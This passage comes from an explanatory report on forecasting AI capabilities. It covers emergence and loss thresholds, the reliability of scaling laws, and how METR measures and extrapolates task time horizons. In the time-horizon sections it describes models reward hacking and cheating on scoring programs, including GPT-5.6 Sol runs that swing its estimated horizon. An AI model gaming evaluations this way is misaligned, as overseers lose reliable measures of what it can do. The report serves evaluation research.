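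Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, challenged the metric explanation more directly. They trained more than 30 models with the same data and basic design, and tested them on 12 datasets. Models with the same loss scored about the same, whether they were small and trained for a long time or larger and trained for less.

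On eight of the datasets, scores improved steadily as loss fell. On the other four, they stayed at chance level until the loss reached about 2.2, then began to rise. These were a broad exam in English called MMLU, a similar exam in Chinese, and a set of math word problems in each language. Du and colleagues found the same turning point on the two exams when they used smooth metrics. The Brier score improved a little before the turning point, but only to the level a model would get by giving all four options equal probability.

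This result counts against the first premise as critics usually word it. When models share the same training data, researchers can tell from a model's loss which of the tested abilities it has. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reviews later work in which the link between loss and ability held across changes in scale, architecture and even the way the model splits text into tokens, as long as the training data stayed the same. The link fails when the training data differs, because a model trained on easy text has a low loss for reasons unrelated to its abilities. Competing developers use different data, so an outsider cannot apply the figure of 2.2 from one company's models to another's.

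The larger difficulty is that researchers found the turning point by watching models pass it. The loss curve above 2.2 gave no sign of it, and Du and colleagues did not promise that larger models would have further turning points. Yudkowsky's remark about watching other planets develop AI applies here. After seeing an ability appear once, a developer can expect it at a similar loss in its next model trained on the same data, but it has no precedent for the first appearance.

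Even a good guess at the turning point gives a wide range of dates, because loss falls slowly as computing power grows. In the invented example above, a model needs about 1,250 times the present computing power to bring the loss from 2.7 to 2.4, and about 27,000 times to bring it to 2.3. If developers quadrupled the computing power of their largest runs every year, they would reach 2.4 in just over five years and 2.3 in a little over seven, so an uncertainty of 0.1 about the turning point makes the date uncertain by more than two years.

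Some jumps would appear under any metric. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) examines a constructed retrieval problem that a transformer, the standard type of language model, can solve at a given difficulty only if it has a minimum number of layers. A model with one layer too few fails under any scoring method. This contradicts the claim that every jump is an artifact of the metric. The jump is also predictable, because the required number of layers follows from the structure of the problem, but few real tasks have a structure this well understood. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes that coincide across several continuous measures, such as word length and vocabulary, but these measures describe the text that small models produce and are far removed from dangerous tasks.

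The two sides have therefore narrowed their disagreement, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents sudden emergence as contested. Poor metrics and small tests produced many of the early examples of sudden jumps. Some jumps remain under better measurement, and even when better measurement removes a jump, the score does not always become predictable.

### When the harm is all-or-nothing

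A 2025 survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, raises the question of whether an ability should count as emergent if it jumps under a pass-or-fail metric but improves gradually under a finer one. The finer metric is probably the better guide to how models learn, but which metric is better for forecasting harm depends on how the harm comes about.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) shows mathematically how a model's observed success can jump from zero to one without any abrupt change inside the model. This can happen if the model's underlying score rises smoothly with scale but it succeeds only when that score exceeds a threshold τ. The underlying score, which is usually recommended as the thing to track, can mislead when the threshold is part of the real task. For example, an attack program that gets through four of five defences has not reached the data behind the fifth,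 so the victim has lost nothing, but edit distance would give the program most of the credit.

In such cases, the choice of metric explains the jump but doesn't make it less dangerous. A smoother metric can help predict the jump, but only if someone knows how the smooth score relates to the harm. Suppose evaluators find that a model succeeds at 95% of the individual steps in network attacks. If a real attack takes 20 steps, the model will complete it about 36% of the time. If it takes 60 steps, the figure is about 5%. The evaluators' score is the same in both cases, so they have to study separately how many steps real attacks take.

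The smooth score is useful as a warning even without that link. If step-by-step success rises from 70% to 80% while full attacks still almost never work, a developer knows that something is improving and can begin more careful tests. Other harms grow gradually, with no single threshold, and suit smooth metrics better. If a model helps criminals write more convincing fraudulent emails, each improvement may bring in a few more victims.

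### How often the forecasts hold

Evidence is mixed on how reliably task scores follow a predictable curve. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) sorted 46 tasks from an earlier study by how scores changed as loss fell. On 18 of them (39%), scores followed a simple curve that a forecaster could extend. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, were too noisy to fit, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then climbed steeply.

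Small choices by researchers changed the results. Lourie and colleagues compared loss measured on ordinary web pages with loss measured on computer code. On a question-answering test, switching between the two reversed which of two training datasets seemed to give better results at the same loss. They also compared two projects that had used many of the same tests but differed in details such as model design and the number of answer options. On a test of common sense, scores rose and fell as scale increased in one project and followed a clean curve in the other.

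One apparent failure, on a test of yes-or-no questions, was much less serious. One project found no trend, but only because its models covered too narrow a range of loss. The other project covered a wider range and found one.

The 39% figure comes from one set of tasks and fairly small models, and it should not be read as the chance that a forecast about a dangerous capability will succeed. Lourie and colleagues present it as a finding about current practice, which better methods might change. The figure also concerns single tasks. The earlier study found clearer trends in averages over dozens of tests, which fits Ganguli and colleagues' observation that general improvement is easier to predict than particular abilities. Someone forecasting cyberattacks needs to predict a particular ability, so a trend in averages is only a partial substitute.

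Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, got better results by predicting how high a score developers can reach with a given amount of pre-training, rather than the score of a typical model. Pre-training is the main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Using several thousand models that had also had further training, they drew a curve that about 98% of the scores should lie below at each level of computing power. The curve is shaped like a flattened S, with scores that start low, rise, then level off.

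They fitted the curve to models from one period and checked it against models from the next period. If the curve held, about 2% of the newer models would score above it.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Attainable score at 10²⁴ FLOP | Did the limit hold over time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | Mixed reasoning problems | 70.0% | Yes |
| GPQA | Advanced science questions | 42.4% | Yes |
| MMLU-Pro | Broad exam questions | 56.3% | Yes |
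| MuSR | Reasoning over long stories | 53.5% | Yes |
| IFEval | Following exact instructions | 82.8% | Mostly; newer models exceeded it in the earliest comparison |
| MATH Level 5 | Hard competition mathematics | 53.9% | No; it kept rising |

On the four stable benchmarks, the share of models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. Zhang and colleagues then tested about 2,400 further models released up to March 2026. The older limits still held on most tasks, with mathematics again the main exception.

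This is the best evidence in the dispute that computing power can predict scores across many developers. It concerns the limit on scores at each level of computing power, which suits a forecast of danger because the most capable model matters more than the average one. But the comparisons between periods covered only amounts of computing power that the earlier models had already used. They show that the limit can stay the same while methods change, but not whether the same curve would predict the scores of a model ten times larger than any before it. Zhang and colleagues also point out that a new kind of training could raise the limit at any level of computing power.

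The limit on a model's score can move a long way, as it did in mathematics. For models with 13 billion parameters, the estimated attainable score on MATH Level 5 rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro it rose from 15% to 52%. Part of the rise may come from training small models on more text, because this comparison fixes the number of parameters but not the computing power. Even so, a forecaster who had treated the early limit for models of that size as permanent would have been badly wrong about mathematics.

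Most of the dangerous capabilities in developers' policies require more than knowledge. An automated cyberattack requires long chains of reasoning and extensive trial and error, so its limit may move more like the limit for mathematics than the one for exam questions. This is a guess by analogy, since none of the six benchmarks measures attacks. If it is right, the most stable of these curves would be the least relevant to cyber thresholds.

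### What happens after pre-training

The difference between mathematics and exam questions has much to do with training that comes after the loss curve ends. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a program or a judge scores the attempts, and the training process adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Meanwhile, the model's loss on ordinary text may barely change or even get worse. Two models with the same pre-training and the same pre-training loss can therefore differ greatly in what they can do.

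In 2023, later training mattered less for many tests. OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning from human feedback had no significant effect on GPT-4's exam results, and that the model did equally well on multiple-choice questions, on average, before and after it. Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern for knowledge in much later data. Models fresh from pre-training already scored close to the limit on MMLU-Pro, but they scored far below it on mathematics and following instructions. For these two abilities, pre-training loss describes the starting point, and later training determines how much of the model's potential a developer realises.

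Pre-training still matters. The highest scores among models given further training rose consistently with pre-training computation, whereas larger models without further training often scored below smaller ones. More pre-training seems to raise what later training can achieve. To use this, a forecaster needs a second curve that relates the effort spent on reinforcement learning to success on the tasks in question. That curve may have its own ceiling and rate of improvement, and there is no reason to expect it to carry over from mathematics, where a program can check the answer, to tasks where checking takes a laboratory and several weeks.

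Computation at run time makes training loss an even weaker guide to ability. A model can do better by writing out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or by trying a task many times and keeping the best result. Neither changes its parameters, so its loss stays the same. Wei and colleagues described an early case in which prompting models to write out their intermediate steps made large models better at mathematical word problems but did not help models trained with less than about 10²³ FLOP. The large models had this potential before anyone thought of the prompt, so the ability arrived before anyone could have measured it.

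Repeated attempts help most when success is easy to recognise. The model described earlier, which completes 20 steps with a success rate of 0.80 on each, finishes the whole task about 1% of the time. If it makes 100 independent attempts and can detect when one has worked, it has about a 69% chance of succeeding at least once. With 300 attempts, the chance is about 97%. An attacker who can test a program on a private copy of the target gets this benefit, and so does a developer who can run the same number of attempts during an evaluation. Someone who has to build and test a physical device each time benefits much less.

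The ability then depends on the user's spending as well as the model. A developer that allows ten attempts per task may see no successes, while an attacker who pays for more attempts succeeds with the same model. If the price of computation halves, the attacker can afford twice as many attempts, and the unchanged model becomes more dangerous at the same cost. A forecast based on pre-training loss cannot include that change, because the loss was fixed when pre-training ended.

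## How time horizons are measured, and how precisely

METR measures the time horizons of finished models, with tools and any training their developers added after pre-training, so its curve reflects improvements that pre-training loss misses. But each point on the curve is a statistical estimate. The critics' second premise is about how rough the resulting forecasts are, and that depends first on the error in each point.

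### From a set of tasks to a number

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, which introduced the method, Kwa and colleagues (2025) wanted to express AI ability in a unit anyone can understand, so they chose human working time. METR's shorter account of the same work, also titled *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), reports that the time a task takes people strongly predicts whether a model will complete it. The models of early 2025 completed almost every task that takes people less than four minutes, but fewer than one in ten of those that take more than about four hours. METR attributes this to models having more trouble stringing many steps together than with any single step.

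The measurement begins with a suite of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest are as simple as looking up a fact, and the longest take a skilled person eight hours or more. Each task has written instructions and a program that scores the result. A long task has to be one connected piece of work, such as repairing a complex system in which every fix reveals a new fault. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* points out that a thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because many people could work on them at the same time.

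METR then pays people with relevant skills and an average of about five years of experience to do the tasks as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the models. Typically about four people attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people succeed in one, two and four hours, the geometric mean is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, which is two hours.

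To test a model, METR connects it to a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools and lets it work in many steps. Staff first choose and adjust the scaffold on a small, separate set of tasks to remove failures unrelated to the model's ability. The model then attempts each task in the main set six times, within limits on time and tokens. Afterwards, METR looks for reward hacking, in which a model gets a passing score by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the task. Several people review the suspicious runs before METR settles the scores.

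The last step turns these successes and failures into a single number. For each model, METR fits a logistic curve:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here t is the human time for a task in minutes, and p is the model's chance of success. The left-hand side is the natural logarithm of the odds of success. A higher α means a more able model, and β sets how much the odds fall each time the task length doubles. At a 50% chance of success, the logarithm of the odds is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β). At 80%, the odds are four to one and their logarithm is 1.39, so the 80% horizon is 2^((α − 1.39)/β).

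Suppose, as an invented example, that the fit gives α = 4.2 and β = 0.6. The curve then predicts these results:

| Human time for the task | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 95% |
| 26 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours 8 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours 32 minutes | 23% |
| 34 hours | 8% |

This model has a 50% horizon of just over two hours and an 80% horizon of 26 minutes. The 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon, roughly the ratio Kwa and colleagues found in their data. The model completes some tasks much longer than its horizon and fails some that are much shorter.

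A 50% horizon describes average success across tasks of that length, and a model's chance of success on any one of them can be much higher or lower. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which at the time had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone worried about a particular attack needs to know which of these groups it would fall into, and the horizon does not show that.

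### Errors in the human times

The task lengths are uncertain too. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalyses METR's data and reports that 29% of the tasks have no valid measured human time, often because too few people succeeded. METR uses an expert's estimate for these. Measured times are scarcest for the longest tasks, which matter most for the newest models. Of the 31 tasks in the January 2026 suite that take eight hours or more, METR had measured human times for only five.

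Measured times may also be too long or too short. METR thinks its times are probably too long, because the people it hires know less about the task than professionals know about similar work in their own jobs. Counting only successful attempts may make the times too short, since the people who give up may be those who would have needed longest. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the human testers were a very small and biased sample of the researchers' peers. He concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the benchmark about whether AI will soon replace workers or threaten our safety.

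The objection doesn't support such a strong conclusion. If every human time were 30% too long, every horizon would also be 30% too long, but the doubling time would not change. The error would matter to someone using the horizon's absolute length, for example to judge whether an AI could carry out a cyberattack that they believe takes a specialist 40 hours. Errors would also distort the trend if they affected the times for long tasks but not short ones. Nobody can rule that out, because only five of the 31 longest tasks have measured times.

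METR computes its published intervals by bootstrapping, which means repeating the calculation many times on random resamples of the task families, tasks and runs. The intervals show how much the horizon depends on the particular tasks in the suite, but they don't account for an error that all the expert estimates share.

### The revisions of 2026

In January 2026, METR released a new version of its measurements called Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, mostly because the old versions were confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored. The suite grew from 170 tasks to 228, and the number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR then re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The table gives the 50% horizons of five of them, with confidence intervals in brackets.

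| Model | Original suite (minutes) | Time Horizon 1.1 (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 5.4 (2.5 to 10.3) | 3.5 (1.6 to 6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28 to 94) | 60 (32 to 106) |
| o3 | 94 (48 to 165) | 121 (74 to 201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68 to 281) | 214 (117 to 480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110 to 1,268) | 320 (170 to 729) |

All five new estimates lie within the old intervals, so those intervals were wide enough to cover the revisions. The additional long tasks also made the estimates more precise, lowering the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times.

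But the changes followed a pattern, with GPT-4's estimated horizon falling and those of newer models rising, although the models themselves were the same. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The new estimates made the trend since 2023 steeper, so a forecaster using the February data would have predicted earlier dates than one using the December data.

METR also switched to different testing software at this time. To check the effect, it ran five models on the original tasks with both systems. The estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164 minutes, and the one for o3 fell from 94 to 78. These differences are small compared with the intervals around the estimates. However, o3 and GPT-4o had significantly higher average scores with the old software, probably because its scaffold suited them slightly better. Their measured ability depended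 a little on elicitation, and so would the ability an attacker could get from them.

In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, the part of the fitting procedure that discourages extreme parameter values. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, according to METR's note that month on the impact of modelling assumptions. An error of 20% is about a third of a doubling, or little more than a month of progress if horizons double every four months, so it hardly matters for a forecast with a range of years.

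The choice of tasks can matter more. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique of the original suite, notes that only 14 tasks were in the range of lengths that mattered most for the newest models, so solving one or two more of them raised a model's horizon considerably. Most of the 14 tested cybersecurity or machine learning, skills that developers were deliberately training their models to have. The critique argues that the horizon may therefore rise faster than ability in other kinds of work, though it does not accuse developers of training for METR's test itself.

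### Where the scale runs out

A logistic fit estimates the 50% point well if the suite has plenty of tasks on both sides of it. When a model solves most of the longest tasks, the 50% point lies beyond them, so the estimate is an extrapolation.

To see how fast the error grows, suppose that all 31 long tasks take people exactly eight hours and that β is known to be 0.6, as in the earlier example. The number of doublings between eight hours and the model's 50% horizon is then the logarithm of its odds of success on these tasks, divided by 0.6.

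| Long tasks solved, out of 31 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| 20 | 16 hours |
| 23 | 27 hours |
| 26 | 54 hours |
| 29 | 176 hours |

Solving 21 tasks instead of 20 raises a model's estimated horizon by about three hours, while solving 27 instead of 26 raises it by about 19 hours. A model that solves all 31 tasks has no finite estimate, because there is no data on where it would begin to fail. In practice, β is also uncertain, so the upper end of the range is even less reliable.

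Real measurements reached this region in early 2026. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the new suite as nearly saturated. In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a horizon of "at least 16 hours" and an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. It also noted there that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

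The top of the Mythos Preview interval is about 6.5 times the bottom, a range of 2.7 doublings. If horizons double every four months, that range equals almost eleven months of progress. A forecaster who extrapolates from only the latest model would carry the error in its estimate into every predicted date. Fitting a line through many models reduces this error.

The lower end of the interval is better supported than the upper end, because it rests on long tasks that the model completed, while the upper end depends on how the model would do on tasks that the suite does not contain. A developer that wants a warning can therefore still use the lower end. The 80% horizon also remains easier to measure for a while because it is shorter. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives it as about four hours for Mythos Preview, which is well within the range of the suite. Moving to a 99%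 horizon would not add much to this advantage. METR says that measuring it would require many more tasks, all of them very short, and that a few broken ones could spoil the result.

Horizon estimates can also depend on how cheating is scored. In June 2026, METR estimated the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it treated the runs in which the model cheated. METR did not consider any of these figures robust. The highest is more than 24 times the lowest, or over four and a half doublings.

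Cheating has such a large effect because the model was already near the top of the scale, where changing the score on a few long tasks from failure to success can add days to the horizon, as in the table above. Neither way of scoring is clearly right. A run in which the model cheated is no evidence that it could do the task honestly, so counting it as a success exaggerates the model's ability. Counting it as a failure may understate that ability, since the model might have succeeded had it tried. For some threats the cheating itself is relevant, because finding a flaw in a scoring program takes some of the same skill as finding a flaw in other software.

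### Equal ratios, unequal steps

METR's formula treats every doubling of task length as the same increase in difficulty, whether from two minutes to four or from ten hours to twenty. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced log₂(t) in the formula with a flexible curve, f(log₂ t), which can rise at varying rates but cannot fall. A more elaborate version also gives each task its own difficulty and allows tasks from the same family to resemble one another.

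Task difficulty for AI systems barely changed between task lengths of 2 and 30 minutes, and rose almost linearly with the logarithm of task length elsewhere. A model is therefore almost as likely to succeed at a typical 30-minute task as at a typical 3-minute one. Raising a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian's estimates predicted success on data left out of the fit better than the usual logistic curve did.

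Some of the early growth in time horizons thus reflected a smaller gain in ability than it seemed to. GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes, and getting from there to 15 minutes may have taken very little improvement. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. The fit does not use release dates, so the growth cannot be an artifact of it.

The flat stretch is also far below the horizons of current models, which lie in the range where difficulty rises with the logarithm of time. The finding is therefore more of a problem for people who extend the trend beyond the suite. Projecting a horizon of several weeks assumes that difficulty keeps rising at the same rate past the longest tasks anyone has tested. Horizons would grow faster than projected if difficulty flattened again, and more slowly if it rose more steeply. We can't tell from METR's data which of these,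 if either, comes next.

### Task times without human trials

Since timing people on long tasks is slow and expensive, some researchers have tried to infer human times from the models' own results. Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, use item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of students at the same time. In their version, a model with ability θ has these odds of completing a task with difficulty b:

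log(p / (1 − p)) = a × (θ − b)

The number a describes how sharply a task separates strong models from weak ones. A task that most models fail gets a high b, even if no one has timed a person on it.

Liu and colleagues used METR's original 170 tasks to convert difficulty into hours. They fitted a straight line relating difficulty to the logarithm of human time, which accounted for 81% of the variation. Each additional unit of difficulty corresponded to about 2.26 times as much human time, so a task three units harder than a one-hour task would take a person about eleven and a half hours. They then estimated times for tasks from other benchmarks, including Cybench, a set of cybersecurity exercises, and report good agreement with the available human times. They estimate that horizons double about every six months, which is also close to METR's original figure.

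The agreement is reassuring, but BRIDGE's result is only partly independent of METR's. BRIDGE gets its unit of time from METR's tasks, so a mistake in METR's human times would carry over to BRIDGE. Its argument for a straight line also assumes that horizons grow exponentially, as METR had found. And if Nguyen and Fithian are right about the flat stretch, a task's difficulty gives little information about whether it takes a person 3 minutes or 30.

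The method helps least with the hardest tasks. Liu and colleagues left out the Cybench tasks that no model solved because they could not reliably estimate how difficult those tasks were. The method therefore has the same problem as extrapolation from zero.

### What METR measures besides horizons

METR responded by building harder tests. Its update of November 20, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers abilities relevant to AI research and development, which, according to its full title, are also getting harder to measure. The new suite includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the old one, as well as more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology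 Review, some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that require judgement than at programming.

METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its researchers found none of them useful. In another task, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has studied AI evaluation, welcomed the move to more creative tests but said much more work was needed.

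The longer tasks address the warning about 16 hours, so forecasters should prefer readings from the new suite to the old figures for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6 Sol. Human times are still uncertain, because METR estimated how long the new tasks would take people. The judgement tasks expose a limit that extending the programming curve would not reveal, since a model could have a horizon of several days on programming tasks and still be unable to produce one useful test.

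METR has also begun to measure AI systems by cost. Its expenditure horizon, described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, is the budget at which people and an AI system achieve the same improvement. The AI system is better value only below that budget. METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It concluded from interviews with two leading contributors and an AI model's estimates that people need about 16 hours of work to make the training 1% faster, which costs roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

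Six AI models then tried to improve on a record from March 2026, with up to $10,000 to spend on each run. GPT-5.5 made the training about 1% faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5% faster, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were noise. The expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. Unlike a suite of pass-or-fail tasks, this test can still measure improvement after a model succeeds, because the training can usually be made even faster. But METR stresses that its estimate of the cost of human work is very uncertain, and the horizon also depends on the price of computation.

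Other evidence comes from inside the companies. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* (2026) reports that METR, for its November 2026 study of Anthropic, used the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and asked staff how much AI helped them. Users of the most capable internal model estimated that they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, though this figure comes from informal polls and interviews. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents had a 46% success rate in October on its researchers' real tasks that would take a person two to four hours. These measures are closer to the thresholds for automated research than METR's programming tasks are, but their records cover months instead of years, so there is much less of a trend to extend.

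## Extrapolating a trend: its shape, its scale and changes in its rate

To get a date from a time-horizon trend, a forecaster needs a starting horizon, a target horizon and a doubling time. Dividing the target by the start and taking the base-2 logarithm gives the number of doublings needed, and multiplying that by the doubling time gives the wait. The critics' second premise is that such forecasts are rough, and how rough depends on the errors in these three inputs. Their fourth premise, that trends last only while the conditions behind them last, concerns whether the doubling time will stay the same.

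### From 16 hours to a month of work

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, and METR estimated its 50% time horizon at 16 hours or more. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, which is 10.4 times as long as 16 hours, or 3.4 doublings. In January 2026 METR published three doubling times, which differ in how far back the trend line goes.

| Trend line starts in | Doubling time | Wait from 16 to 167 hours | Month-long horizon reached | Further wait to 2,000 hours |
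|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | about 660 days | early 2028 | about 700 days |
| 2023 | 131 days | about 440 days | mid-2027 | about 470 days |
| 2024 | 89 days | about 300 days | early 2027 | about 320 days |

The choice of starting year changes the predicted date by a year, and uncertainty in the model's own horizon matters about as much. METR's interval for Mythos Preview ran from 8.5 to 55 hours, so a month-long horizon was between 1.6 and 4.3 doublings away. Across the three doubling times, that is 140 to 840 days, or from August 2026 to July 2028. Errors in the horizon and in the growth rate are correlated, which makes the extremes of this range more plausible than they would otherwise be. If the true horizon was 55 hours, recent growth was also faster than the trend line shows.

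The last column shows how much uncertainty about the target adds to the forecast. If a danger begins somewhere between a work-month and a work-year of 2,000 hours, the forecaster has to allow for up to 700 more days. METR's harder tests of November 2026 can reduce the error in the starting point, but only evidence about the danger itself can establish the time horizon at which it begins.

A range of almost two years is too wide to use as a date, but it was an urgent warning in April because its early end was less than five months away.

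### Four curves through the same points

The calculation above assumes that horizons keep doubling at a constant rate. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical reanalysis posted in early 2026, tests how well the data support that assumption. Like BRIDGE, it uses item response theory, but it also models how ability grows over time, using four possible curves. Ability is measured on a logarithmic scale, so a straight line means the horizon grows exponentially. A quadratic curve means the doubling time keeps shrinking. A power law can curve upward or downward, and a saturating curve levels off at a ceiling.

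All four predicted the METR results left out of the fit about equally well, but their forecasts of when the 50% horizon will reach two distant marks differ a good deal. The 95% intervals are in brackets.

| Growth in ability | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
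| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Saturating | almost never | almost never |

The post's figure of 125 years comes from forecasts of a fully automated programmer. At the post's doubling time of 4.3 months, a model with a five-hour horizon in late 2025 would reach 167 hours about a year before the linear date in the table, so the post's month is apparently longer than 167 working hours.

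Excluding the saturating curve, the choice of shape moves the central date by ten months for the nearer mark and by two and a half years for the farther one. Shape matters little when forecasting a few doublings ahead, but a forecast of ten or more doublings depends on it. The intervals are also too narrow, according to the post itself, because they were calculated as if the human time for every task were known exactly.

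METR replied that it has data going back to 2019, and guessed that a straight line or a slightly bent power law would fit the whole period best. The post's author then refitted the curves to all the data and still could not tell which was best. The longer record has a visible bend at about the time of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in mid-2024, which no single smooth curve fitted well. The author also tried a curve that rises to infinity on a definite date. The estimated date barely moved from the initial assumption, so the data contained no information about it.

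Since the data do not settle the trend's shape, forecasters rely on arguments about what long tasks are like. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, doubts that a year-long task is difficult in the way a one-hour task is. Most year-long projects consist of smaller pieces that a team can do in parallel, whereas nobody can usefully divide an hour of debugging among several people. If AI systems could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some of them might manage a larger project and assign pieces of it to the others. Horizons would then grow faster than exponentially, and going from a work-month to a work-year would take much less time than the table of doubling times suggests. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might itself take two months.

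The reanalysis also concluded that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long. Tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, so succeeding 80% of the time at tasks of average difficulty is not the same as succeeding 80% of the time at tasks picked at random. For example, a model might complete 80% of average two-hour tasks, 95% of easy ones and 20% of hard ones. If half of the tasks are average, a quarter easy and a quarter hard, it completes only 69% overall. The hard tasks lower the overall rate more than the easy ones raise it, because success cannot go above 100%. METR had reported an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The reanalysis estimated 21 minutes for tasks of average difficulty and less than one minute for tasks picked at random.

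That conclusion is doubtful. METR fits its curve to all tasks of a given length, so the hard ones already pull its 80% figure down, and the post's author admitted misdescribing METR's method. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent leading models. The disagreement most likely arises because many task lengths are experts' guesses, and the post counted errors in those guesses as real differences in difficulty. The question matters to anyone who thinks a danger depends on AI succeeding reliably, because in the post's own tables, switching from average tasks to random ones delays the one-month mark by 11 to 20 months.

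The saturating curve is the one that people hoping for a slowdown have in mind. In early 2026 a team from Wharton, the business school, fitted curves to METR's data and predicted that growth would soon flatten. According to the essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, the next model to come out landed above the predicted curve. (A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve, and the logistic curve is the usual example.)

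Logistic forecasts of this kind are fragile for a mathematical reason. If x is the horizon that exponential growth would give and K is the ceiling, the logistic curve gives

x / (1 + x/K)

When x is five hours, a ceiling of 100 hours gives a horizon of 4.76 hours and a ceiling of 1,000 hours gives 4.98. These differ by less than 5%, whereas METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5, whose horizon was about five hours, ran from under three hours to over twelve. Fitting a curve to such data therefore cannot locate a distant ceiling. A model above the predicted curve shows that the flattening did not come when the Wharton team expected it, but it could still come later.

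### Scores on a common scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index uses a different vertical axis. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind it. They assume that a model m taking a benchmark b gets a score of

σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is its sharpness in separating models, and σ is the logistic curve. BRIDGE's formula has the same form, but for single tasks. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If α is 2, a model half a unit above the difficulty scores 73%, and one a full unit above it scores 88%.

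Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared through other models that took both tests. Adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty would leave all predicted scores unchanged, so the researchers had to choose a zero point and used the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common sense. On this scale, the first GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. Epoch's public index rescales and shifts these numbers so that GPT-5 scores 150.

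The formula contains no dates, yet the best models' capability rose along a fairly straight line, at 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). Capability also tracked METR's results. Across the models with both measurements, it accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, according to the rule

horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

A straight line on the index therefore corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon, with a doubling time of about four months. By simple extrapolation, Ho and colleagues expected a horizon of 17 weeks in October 2028, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. The top of that interval is more than eleven times the bottom, though the growth rates behind them look similar. Over three years, growth of 0.45 and 0.67 units a year leads to capabilities 0.66 units apart, and because the horizon grows exponentially with the index, that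 gap corresponds to a factor of eleven in the horizon.

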